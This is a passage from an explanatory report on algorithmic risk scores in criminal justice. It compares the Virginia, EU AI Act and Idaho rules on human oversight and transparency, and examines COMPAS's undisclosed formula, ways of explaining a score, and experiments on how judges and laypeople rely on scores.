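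The amendments also narrowed the clause on challenges. The enrolled bill referred to challenges to the use of "any such tool, recommendation, or prediction", but the enacted version no longer mentions the tool. According to the staff summary for legislators, the amendments removed the requirement that the use of a tool be open to challenge. The summary omits that the clause still covers recommendations and predictions. A defendant can still object to his own score. Someone who wants to argue that no court should use the tool at all has lost a helpful phrase, but possibly nothing more, since the clause only ever referred to challenges that other law permits.

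### Which risk scores the AI Act bans and which it regulates

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, meaning they are lawful if the system and its users meet certain requirements. Risk scores in criminal justice can fall into either group, and some of the simplest may fall into neither.

The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a points scale whose weights a committee chose is probably outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a scale whose designers estimated the weights by regression, rounded them and then fixed them. Most risk instruments in use are simple sums of this kind, so whether the Act covers them may depend on how courts read the definition.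 Virginia's definition is broad enough to avoid most of this problem.

Article 5 bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's traits or behaviour from personal data) or on an assessment of personality. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. "Solely" applies here to the basis for the prediction, whereas in Virginia's enrolled bill it applied to the basis for the judge's decision. A system can therefore fall under the European ban however carefully a judge reads its output, and a judge could have broken the Virginia rule even with an excellent instrument.

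Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, when the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. Under the Act, these authorities include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, which would normally cover prison and probation services. Another entry covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. A score that a probation service prepares for a judge fits the entry on reoffending fairly well. Software that the court runs itself would have to come under the judicial entry, which its drafters seem to have written more with legal research in mind.

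It is unclear how far the ban applies to an ordinary reoffending scale. Earlier convictions are verifiable facts, but computing a risk from them is still profiling. The legislators probably did not mean to ban such scales altogether, since a full ban would have left little for the entry on reoffending to regulate.

The AI Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions from its high-risk rules, but it does not exempt any system that profiles people. Because a risk score profiles people, its maker cannot avoid the rules by arguing that the judge makes the final decision.

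The ban on crime prediction has applied since 2 February 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls the postponement the most consequential of the changes. The amending law also added bans on certain sexual imagery to Article 5, but it did not change the ban on crime prediction or Article 14, on human oversight.

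The Omnibus loosened a related duty on training. Organisations that supply or use AI must now take measures to help their staff understand it, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. A court could apparently meet this duty by offering a course, even if some judges who attended still misread the scores.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

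Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
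- interrupt the system's operation.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An unexplained label of "moderate risk" in a report would be hard to reconcile with these provisions.

Article 14 is still hard to enforce against a judge who adopts a recommendation without reading it. It requires that she be able to disregard the score, but not that she think about it before adopting it. If many judges behaved as she did, a regulator might conclude that the provider had designed the system badly or that the court had trained them badly. European data protection law probably offers a better argument in her individual case. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed rules of this kind in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He notes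 that the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and that a separate directive applies similar restrictions in criminal law enforcement. Under official guidance on the regulation, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. If courts applied the same reasoning to the directive, a sentence based on an unread recommendation might count as automated even though a judge signed it.

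Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person subject to a decision based on the output of a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can restrict the right.

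This right may give a defendant less than it seems to. The 22-year-old scored on the invented scale in the opening section missed a recommendation of probation because he got 4 points for being under 25. An explanation under Article 86 should cover the judge's use of a risk score and the reasons for choosing prison, but it need not clearly cover the 4 points. It is also unclear whom he should ask. The right is to an explanation from the organisation that used the system and made the decision, but in his case the probation service produced the score and the judge passed the sentence, so each might refer him to the other.

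### Idaho's law on access to the calculations

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) requires all pretrial risk assessment tools to be transparent, though it covers bail and not sentencing. The public may inspect, audit and test the documents and data behind a tool, including the records used to build and validate it. When a court has considered a score, a party to the case may review all the calculations and data that produced it. Nobody who builds or uses a tool may invoke trade secrets to keep the underlying material from a defendant who seeks it in court.

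The last of these provisions would have removed Northpointe's main ground for secrecy in a case like *Loomis*. In *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), the privacy advocacy group EPIC called Idaho the first state with a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial tools. Counsel Stack's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2026) still lists the 2019 act as the only entry in the section's legislative history.

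The bill as introduced went further and would have barred the use of an algorithm until somebody showed it to be "free of bias", meaning that it predicted successfully at the same rate for protected groups as for others and had balanced error rates between them. Those two conditions may be impossible to meet together, depending on what "predict successfully" means. Suppose an algorithm flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested and 30% of those who are not, in each of two groups of 100, so its error rates are balanced. If 50 people in one group are rearrested, it flags 30 of them and 15 others, so 67% of the people it flags are rearrested. If 20 people in the other group are rearrested, it flags 12 of them and 24 others, so only 33% of the people it flags are rearrested. The legislature dropped the bias requirement before passing the bill, which left a law about access with no standard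 that an algorithm must meet.

Idaho's law doesn't require a human decision-maker or any reasons from the judge. It helps only if a defence lawyer has the time and skill to go through the calculations, which is a lot to expect at a bail hearing. But for anyone who suspects a mistake, it is more useful than Virginia's right to challenge, because it provides the material needed for a challenge.

Other legislatures have considered rules on human review that do not focus on courts. The Illinois bill *HB3567*, for example, would bar state agencies from using automated decision systems without "continuous meaningful human review" and would require impact assessments. The House sent the bill back to the Rules Committee in March 2026.

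### Green's case against oversight rules

The laws above mostly assume that a person who can overrule a score will protect people from its mistakes. Green thinks this assumption is false and that rules based on it do harm. He collected 41 policies from around the world, including the *Loomis* and *Malenchik* rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a human keeps discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He regards the "solely" rules as the least demanding and the "meaningful" rules as the most. Virginia's bill began close to the "meaningful" rules and ended up, if anything, less demanding than the "solely" rules.

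Green argues that bans on solely automated decisions do little in criminal courts, because a person already makes the decision there and even nominal involvement satisfies the rule. Preserving discretion does not help much either, since experiments have found that people judge poorly which predictions are accurate. They reject good advice and follow bad advice, so their overrides often make the results worse. The "meaningful" rules are meant to fix this by requiring people to understand the system and avoid depending on it. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. That is a problem for the AI Act, which relies partly on the overseer remaining aware of automation bias.

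His more general reason for doubt is that agencies usually adopt an instrument because they believe it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its errors. Deciding whether a prediction is wrong can be harder than making one from scratch.

Green argues that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it can make things worse by giving officials a reason to approve a tool they would otherwise reject. His main example is *Loomis*, since a judge's discretion does not make COMPAS more accurate. Oversight rules also shift blame onto the people who use the tool. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put an unreliable system into use.

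The argument about legitimacy fits *Loomis* well, because the court explicitly relied in part on the judge's discretion when it permitted the scores. Green supports the broader claim about governments only with examples, and doesn't estimate how many tools agencies would have rejected without the promise of oversight. Virginia's sentencing worksheet was in use well before the 2025 statute, so the statute cannot explain why the state adopted it. The statute could still make the worksheet harder to challenge if courts treat a human's involvement as the only protection a defendant needs.

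Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it. The agency would first show that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision is suitable for an algorithm to influence. Then it would test how well people oversee the tool. Researchers would watch how ordinary people use it in a laboratory, try ways to improve the results, and repeat the experiment with the professionals who will use it. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. His model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the tool's use, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

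Sentencing requires a great deal of discretion, so under this scheme judges would by default decide without a risk score. They could use a score only if the instrument that produced it was trustworthy, and only to the extent that rigorous research showed the instrument improved judges' decisions.

The final AI Act, which the EU adopted two years after his article, includes a small part of this. Before public bodies use a high-risk system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and the assessment must describe how humans will oversee the system. They do not have to test whether the overseers can spot a wrong score, and no one outside the public body has to approve the plan.

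### Whether removing the judge's discretion would be worse

An obvious reply to Green is that a human overseer who only occasionally notices errors or reasons for mercy is still better than none. If the score were binding, an officer could send someone to prison by counting a conviction twice, and the judge could not correct the error. The judge also could not show mercy to a young defendant whose age had raised his score.

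Green agrees with much of this. He writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight", and he thinks that decisions involving ethical judgement need a person. He would instead remove the score until someone has shown that it helps. The disagreement is therefore over whether a judge does better with a score than without one, and Green's evidence on that question is less decisive. Much of it shows that people override algorithms badly, so that a person with a score often predicts worse than the score alone would. That person may still predict better than they would without the score, and Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve human predictions. He also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

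A risk score could help a judge forecast reoffending more accurately and still lead her to pass worse sentences, because she might give too little thought to blame. Green reports that in simulated sentencing and bail decisions, seeing a risk assessment led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A judge might not notice this change, and none of the laws discussed here would reveal it. This is a good reason to test instruments with judges before courts adopt them, whether or not Green is right about legitimacy. The tests would have to compare the sentences judges pass with and without the score, which is harder than checking predictions.

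### What the laws require on paper

The table covers only what each law itself requires. Other rules may impose further requirements, such as a general duty on judges to give reasons for a sentence.

| Law | A human decision-maker | An explanation | Reasons for departing from the score | Reasons for following it | Published override data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia § 19.2-11.14, as enacted | Yes, but "involvement" is enough | No | No | No | No |
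| Virginia's bill as introduced (never in force) | Yes, a qualified person who reviews and approves the output | No | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, competent overseers who can disregard the output | Yes, on request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No separate duty | No separate duty | No |
| Idaho § 19-1910 (bail only) | No | No, but a party can review the calculations and data | No | No | No duty to collect it, though records on a tool's use and validation are open |

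## COMPAS: what a judge would need to see in order to question a score

A right to challenge a risk score is of little use to someone who can't find out how the score was calculated. Loomis could check the answers on his COMPAS form, which the court thought was enough, but he couldn't see how much each answer had added to his score. COMPAS is a good case for working out what else he would have needed, because its maker has published part of the method, researchers have tried to reconstruct more of it from the scores, and a prisoner in New York worked out the effect of one question by comparing his form with other prisoners' forms.

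### What the maker of COMPAS discloses

Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, outlines its score for violent reoffending in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The score has five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance (such as failures under supervision), and problems with work and education. The guide combines them like this:

$$
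\begin{aligned}
\text{violence score} = {} & (\text{age}\times -w) + (\text{age at first arrest}\times -w) + (\text{history of violence}\times w)\\
& + (\text{work and education}\times w) + (\text{noncompliance}\times w)
\end{aligned}
$$

The guide prints every weight as $w$, although the weights differ. A reader learns that being older lowers the score and a violent record raises it, but not by how much. The last three inputs are scales that combine up to 26 answers from a questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the documentation lists the questions that go into each scale but not the rule for combining them.

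The software then ranks the result against a norm group, a sample of earlier offenders, and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that about 70% of the norm group had lower scores, but a judge could easily misread it as an 80% chance of reoffending. Each agency picks its own norm group, such as people in prison or on probation, so the same answers can produce different deciles in different places. By default the software compares men with men and women with women, which suggests how sex enters the score, a point the two sides in *Loomis* disputed.

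Even the number of inputs has caused confusion. Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) described COMPAS as having 137 features. equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has six inputs, and that most of the 137 measure needs, which matter for treatment and don't affect the risk score. Part of the gap exists because 137 is a count of individual answers and six is a count of combined scales.

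The guide is most informative about results that surprise probation officers. In one example, a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 scores only 3 for violence risk, despite being in the top decile for history of violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8. A judge who read this would know that age can outweigh a violent record, but still couldn't tell how much of a particular defendant's 8 came from his age.

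### What outsiders have reconstructed

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the age part of the formula from the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked at people with no apparent criminal history before the current arrest, whose scores should depend on little besides age. If the printed formula were exact, the lowest scores at each age would fall along a straight line, because each extra year would lower the score by the same amount. They found a bent line instead. An extra year lowered the violence score by about 0.2 before age 22 but by only about 0.025 after 48.

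This fits the guide's own example fairly well. On the reconstructed line, being 25 instead of 51 adds about 1.3 to the raw score. Under the guide's national cut-offs, the raw scores of someone in decile 3 and someone in decile 8 differ by 1.0 to 1.5.

The company's researchers did not exactly deny the finding. In a reply quoted in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), they called the printed formula "clearly informal" and said that a guide for practitioners was no place to discuss transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that the effect of age in COMPAS probably is nonlinear. They reasonably answered that a practitioner who sees an equation will assume it is the one COMPAS uses.

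The rest of the reconstruction is much weaker, and nobody outside the company can check how accurate it is. The researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. They first counted charges and found little connection between criminal history and the scores. COMPAS counts arrests, and when the researchers did the same, the connection became somewhat clearer.

How much has changed since then is unclear. In its 2020 reply, the company stated that every agency using its instruments "already has full access" to the variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues observe that the agency is not the defendant. The claim also seems hard to reconcile with *Loomis*, where even the state's lawyer could tell the justices little about how COMPAS worked. Rudin and colleagues also wrote that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect it from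 copying without hiding it. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still described the documentation as limited, but they cited the 2020 article, so their review is weak evidence about later disclosures.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, in July 2016, a New York parole board denied him parole. Although this was not a sentencing case, it shows how a secret formula affects someone with a specific complaint. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer with the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

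Rodríguez had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and had a job waiting. The board still cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct as a significant concern. On his form, the evaluator had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez thought this was plainly wrong. But without the weights, he couldn't tell whether the answer had made him high-risk or had hardly mattered.

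Rodríguez found out by looking at other prisoners' results. One man's form matched his in everything except question 19. Another man had a "yes" changed to "no" on reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1. Rodríguez couldn't see the formula and had to assume that nothing else important differed, so this wasn't proof. But it persuaded the staff member responsible for his assessment, who wrote in September that someone should change the answer before Rodríguez's next hearing.

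Nobody did. He filed a formal complaint. In January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score, and the commissioners released him anyway.

Rudin and colleagues say that Rodríguez was denied parole because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Wexler, who corresponded with him and interviewed him, says that he did show this and still could not get the error corrected. Her account is probably more reliable, and it suggests that secrecy was only part of his problem. If the weights had been published, he would not have had to work out the error's effect himself, but he would still have needed an official with a duty to fix the form by a certain date. Question 19 also calls for an opinion, so seeing the points for a "yes" would not have settled who deserved one. Rodríguez noticed that some men with recent violence on their records had received a "no".

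### A score with nothing hidden

The invented scale from the opening section has only three items, so it is easy to show in full. Suppose a 26-year-old man has one earlier felony conviction and was on probation at the time of his offence. The officer preparing his presentence report finds the conviction in two databases and enters it twice.

| Item | Rule | As entered | Points | Correct entry | Points |
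|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 points if under 25 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 2 points each | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| On probation at the time | 3 points if yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Total | | | 7 | | 5 |
| Band | Low 0–5, moderate 6–10, high 11 and above | | Moderate | | Low |

The duplicate moves him from the low band to the moderate one, so he loses the recommendation of probation, which this scale gives only to the low band. The same mistake would raise a 22-year-old with the same record from 9 to 11, which moves him from moderate to high. His recommendation would stay the same, because both bands get the ordinary guideline sentence, but the judge would now see "high risk" at the top of the page.

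A list of the recorded entries shows which facts went into the score, but it is useful for checking them only if it includes the source of each one. If the list gives case numbers instead of just "two earlier felony convictions", a defence lawyer can see when the same case has been counted twice. There also has to be a procedure for correcting the list, as Rodríguez found.

Longer forms offer more chances for error. If officers got 1% of entries wrong at random, about 3% of forms with three entries would contain a mistake, compared with 63% of forms with a hundred. Short forms can still contain serious errors. Rudin and colleagues describe a California bail case, under a very simple scoring system, in which someone entered a criminal history that was far too short. The court released the man, who allegedly killed a bystander before his trial. Defendants have no reason to report errors that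 make their scores too low, so a system that relies on their complaints will mostly catch errors that make scores too high. The prosecutor therefore needs to see the entries as well.

The points per item show how much each entry affects the score. The lawyer for the 26-year-old can prove the duplicate without them, but she needs them to know whether it is worth raising in court. They show her that it adds 2 points, which is enough to change his band.

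The points also help a judge to use facts that aren't on the form. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge who can't see how much a conviction counts can't tell how much weight to give, say, a drug treatment programme that the person has just finished. With the invented scale, the judge can at least ask whether finishing the programme should offset one felony conviction, though the points don't settle the question. The sheet also shows that being under 25 adds 4 points, but the judge would need the research behind the scale to know whether 4 is right.

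### What happened to people with similar scores

To know how often people with a given score go on to offend, a judge needs an observed rate, which neither the entries nor the points provide. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, found that 16.9% of people in the low COMPAS band were rearrested, against 32.7% in the medium band and 53.8% in the high band. These figures are much more informative than the labels, because a judge who saw only "high risk" might have guessed a rearrest rate far above 54%.

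A rate on its own can still mislead. It depends on what counts as the outcome, since an arrest for shoplifting may count the same as an arrest for robbery. It also depends on how long researchers followed people, because more will have been arrested after five years than after one. Some offences also never reach the data. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), a study behind one COMPAS bail scale might have missed felonies that some defendants committed outside Kent County.

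The sample size matters too. Suppose researchers followed 400 people in the moderate band of the invented scale, which runs from 6 to 10, and police rearrested 140 of them within two years. The rate is 35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 40%. The 26-year-old's recorded score is 7. If 100 of the 400 people scored exactly 7 and police rearrested 28 of them, the rate for that score is 28%, with an interval of about 19% to 37%. A rate for a narrower group is more relevant because it describes people more like him, but it is less certain because the group is smaller. If a report prints only one of the two rates, the judge can't see this trade-off.

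Even the wider interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for changes in policing since the study or differences between the people studied and the people this judge sees.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced a different score or band. Rodríguez in effect made one when he found a man whose form differed from his own only on question 19.

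For the 26-year-old with a recorded score of 7, one such explanation is that he would have been in the low band with one felony conviction instead of two. This explanation is short and directs the judge to the mistake. It is equally true that he would have been in the low band if he had not been on probation, since 7 − 3 = 4. Both changes involve a single item, though the first is smaller in points. If the software printed only the second explanation, the judge would have an accurate explanation that drew attention away from the error.

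Only one single-item change would put the 22-year-old with a correct score of 9 in the low band. If he were 25 or older, he would score 5. Removing his conviction leaves 7 and removing his probation leaves 6, both moderate. This is useless to him as advice because he can't change his age, but it is useful to the judge, who learns that the recommendation would be probation if he were at least 25 and nothing else were different.

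People can also read too much into these explanations, which describe how the score would change, not how the person's behaviour would change. If a court ended the 22-year-old's probation, his score on a scale that included his current status would drop by 3 points, but he would be no less likely to reoffend.

### Dividing the score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a score among its inputs. The best-known way of doing this comes from Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist who wanted a fair way to divide the gains from a joint effort. To apply it to a risk score, start from the average score in some reference group. Replace the group's entries with the person's own, one item at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. Repeat this for every possible order of the items, then average the changes for each item. In symbols, the share of item $i$ is

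$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ items and $S is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the average score when the items in $S$ have the person's own values and the rest have values from the reference group. The difference in brackets is how much the average score changes when item $i$ is also set to the person's value. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the items in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The items' shares add up to the person's score minus the reference group's average.

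On a point scale the order makes no difference, and each item's share is the person's points minus the average points for that item. The next table compares the 26-year-old with invented averages for the reference group, then with someone who has no points.

| Item | Points as entered | Group average | Share compared with the average | Share compared with a person with no points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
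| Age | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 4 | 3 | +1 | +4 |
| On probation at the time | 3 | 1 | +2 | +3 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | +2 | +7 |

Both sets of shares are correct, but they rank the items differently. The convictions matter most compared with someone who has no points, but they seem minor compared with the average, because most people in the group have some, and probation then comes first. A judge using the average to explain a surprising score might therefore check the probation entry and miss the duplicate, which alone is worth 2 points. An attribution is close to meaningless unless it names its reference group, and on a scale this simple the judge is better off with the points.

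### What the score leaves out

Finally, the judge needs a list of relevant facts that the score ignores. COMPAS leaves out the current offence because the company found that it did not help to predict violence in general. Rudin and colleagues mention a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier charges and got the lowest possible score, 1. A judge who read that score as an assessment of the kidnapping would be mistaken. The company warns about this in its guide and recommends separate instruments for sexual and domestic assault, where details of the current offence do help prediction.

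Knowing what the scale leaves out also helps a judge avoid counting the same thing twice. The sheet for the 26-year-old should show that the scale excludes the current offence, his job and any treatment, but includes his convictions. The judge can then weigh his job separately, and should be wary of adding anything for his record.

No list of facts can be complete, and a missing fact may already affect the score indirectly. If unemployed people tend to have more convictions, the points for convictions partly reflect unemployment. A judge who raises her estimate because the defendant has no job may be counting some of the same risk twice. She could learn how much only from a study that included both facts.

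### Explaining a complex model after the fact

The explanation of a point-scale score is exact because it is the calculation itself. Anyone can add 0, 4 and 3 and get 7. If the sheet listed the wrong points, the error would show up in the total.

A complex model offers no such check. For example, an invented model might add 6 points when a person is both under 25 and on probation, and nothing when only one of these is true. A young man on probation then scores 6 points more than someone who is neither, and the Shapley formula attributes 3 of those points to his age and 3 to his probation. If his lawyer proves that his probation had ended before the offence, a judge who reads the attribution in the natural way will take off 3 points, but the correct score is 6 points lower. The formula divided the points correctly, but its two numbers can't show that each factor matters only together with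 the other. A random forest can contain thousands of such combinations.

Another approach is to fit a simple model to the complex one's outputs and explain the simple one instead. The substitute may match most scores closely and still be wrong about the defendant in court. It may also match the scores while relying on different factors from the original, as may have happened with COMPAS.

ProPublica's regression of COMPAS scores found that black defendants got higher scores even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. But ProPublica assumed that the effect of age was linear. Rudin and colleagues argue that this invalidates the result, because black defendants in Broward County were younger on average and the effect of age seems to be curved. After removing their reconstructed age curve, they predicted the rest of the general score with and without race. The typical error of their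 best model was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. Two models can therefore match COMPAS about equally well even though only one uses race, so a close match doesn't prove how COMPAS calculates its scores. This also applies to Rudin and colleagues' age curve, which they acknowledge is a reconstruction.

For COMPAS, this is mostly avoidable. According to Rudin and colleagues, the company says the model is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. If so, the weights, the transformations and the table of cut-offs would be enough to explain any score exactly. COMPAS is hard to explain because its maker keeps these secret, whereas the random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board would be hard to explain even if everyone could read its code.

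### The trade-secret defence

The argument for secrecy is the usual one for protecting intellectual property. Northpointe spent years developing COMPAS, and a rival who could read the formula could sell a copy without doing the research. If courts forced companies to disclose their methods, fewer companies might invest in new instruments or sell them to governments.

Wexler accepts that this could justify keeping a formula from competitors, but she doesn't think it justifies keeping one from a defendant. In civil lawsuits, judges often order a company to share secrets under a protective order, which punishes anyone who leaks them. A federal judge once ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its recipe under one, though the company conceded some of the disputed facts instead. In her law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret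 privilege at all. She also found companies that manage without secrecy. The maker of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA, lets defence teams inspect its code under a protective order and claims 54% of the American market.

A protective order would have helped Loomis, because his lawyer could have hired an expert to examine the weights. But researchers still could not check the formula in public, and each defendant would have to pay for the same inspection again.

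Rudin and colleagues reply, more basically, that courts don't need a secret formula because simple public ones predict about as well. One example predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 19 or 20, is aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age. They don't recommend using this rule, but they point out that anyone can read it and object to it. A defence lawyer might ask, for instance, why it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age.

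Dressel and Farid supplied the best-known evidence for this reply in 2018. They found that a formula with just two inputs, age and the number of earlier convictions, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. Farid said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that more complicated algorithms never improved on this formula. Dressel and Farid also showed 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions of defendants each. These people's predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. This second result now looks like a weaker argument against statistics than the first, because Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same figures under similar conditions but also found that algorithms can outperform people.

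The company objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their two-input formula on the same data, which can make a formula look better than it is. This is a fair concern in general, but the effect is small when a formula has only two inputs and the sample is large. The company also said that the matching results confirmed the accuracy of COMPAS. They may, but courts have little reason to accept a secret formula that performs no better than a public one.

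Replacing COMPAS would change who gets the label "high risk", because two instruments can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals. COMPAS also measures treatment needs, which a two-input formula doesn't. For predicting reoffending, however, the evidence favours public scales. Brenner and colleagues (2020) note that some states already use transparent arithmetic scoring for parole decisions.

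### From an explained score to a sentence

Suppose the officer removes the duplicate, which leaves the 26-year-old with a score of 5. His lawyer and the prosecutor agree on every entry. The sheet shows the points, what the scale leaves out, and the low band's two-year rearrest rate of 18%. The instrument recommends probation.

The judge may know that he broke into a house while an elderly woman was asleep upstairs. The scale doesn't include the current offence, and adding it might not change the forecast, but the offence clearly bears on what he deserves. She must also decide whether an 18% chance of rearrest is too high for probation, which depends on what the arrests were for and on what prison would do to him. She can't rely on the cut-off of 5 to decide this, because somebody chose it. Jessica Eaglin, a legal scholar, argues that the people who build these instruments make many such choices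 without guidance from the law, including choices about the purpose of punishment.

The corrected sheet gives the judge good grounds for rejecting the score of 7, and she can explain exactly where the 5 came from. Whether she then chooses probation or prison, her reasons must include something about the crime and the man that the calculation leaves out.

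## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice a wrong score

The lawyer for the 26-year-old could prove that an officer had counted a conviction twice because she had the entries, the points and the court records. Most experiments on explanations give people much less information. Participants read a short description of a defendant, or of something unrelated such as a used car, and receive a computer's advice. The researchers know which advice is wrong. An explanation helps people notice errors if they reject wrong advice more often with it than without it, but don't reject good advice more often too.

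In studies of reoffending, "wrong" usually means that the prediction didn't come true. If a program predicts that a man will reoffend and he doesn't, the researchers count an error, even if nothing in his file could have revealed it. Participants are therefore unlikely to catch all of these errors, however good the explanation is.

### How far a score moves people

Explaining a score can matter only if the score itself affects decisions, and a prediction shown without an explanation can have a fairly small effect. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom reported jury experience, whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County would commit another crime within two years. The setting was bail, not sentencing. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction and a reminder that the program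 was right for 68% of defendants. They could then change their answer, and did in 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%).

This figure understates the program's influence because participants already agreed with it in 72% of cases. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, a reliance level (as defined in the opening section) of about 23%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but it would have been higher if they had copied the program every time.

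Participants switched towards predicting no new crime twice as often as they switched the other way. The researchers had expected lenient advice to have more effect because of the presumption of innocence. But their counts also fit a simpler explanation, which is that participants initially expected more reoffending than the program did, so the program was more lenient in most disagreements. The advice led to a net reduction of about 18% in the disagreements where the program was more lenient, and about 26% in those where it was harsher.

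The researchers then tried to increase the program's influence. Telling participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no clear difference, and neither did paying them for accuracy. These groups had only 20 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Paying participants to follow the program's advice did increase its influence, which fits Albright's finding about incentives in bail decisions.

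A larger experiment found more influence. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online and asked each of them to estimate the chance that 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested if released before trial, which is again a bail question. About half the participants also saw a risk score. Each estimate earned a reward based on

$$\text{reward} = 1-(\text{prediction}-\text{outcome})^2$$

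where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average reward was 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the score alone would have earned 0.807. These numbers are less impressive than they look. About 30% of the released defendants in the full dataset committed a violation. If the defendants in the experiment were similar, a participant who answered "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score.

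Participants were also bad at telling when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy had no detectable relationship with how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do. Both results weaken the case for a safeguard that relies on people knowing when to overrule the score.

The score also affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently. To measure its influence, Green and Chen took the gap between the score and the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, and calculated how much of that gap closed when people saw the score. When the score was higher than the average estimate, 68% of the gap closed for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, about 60% closed for both. Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score did for 30% of Black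 defendants, compared with 22% of white defendants.

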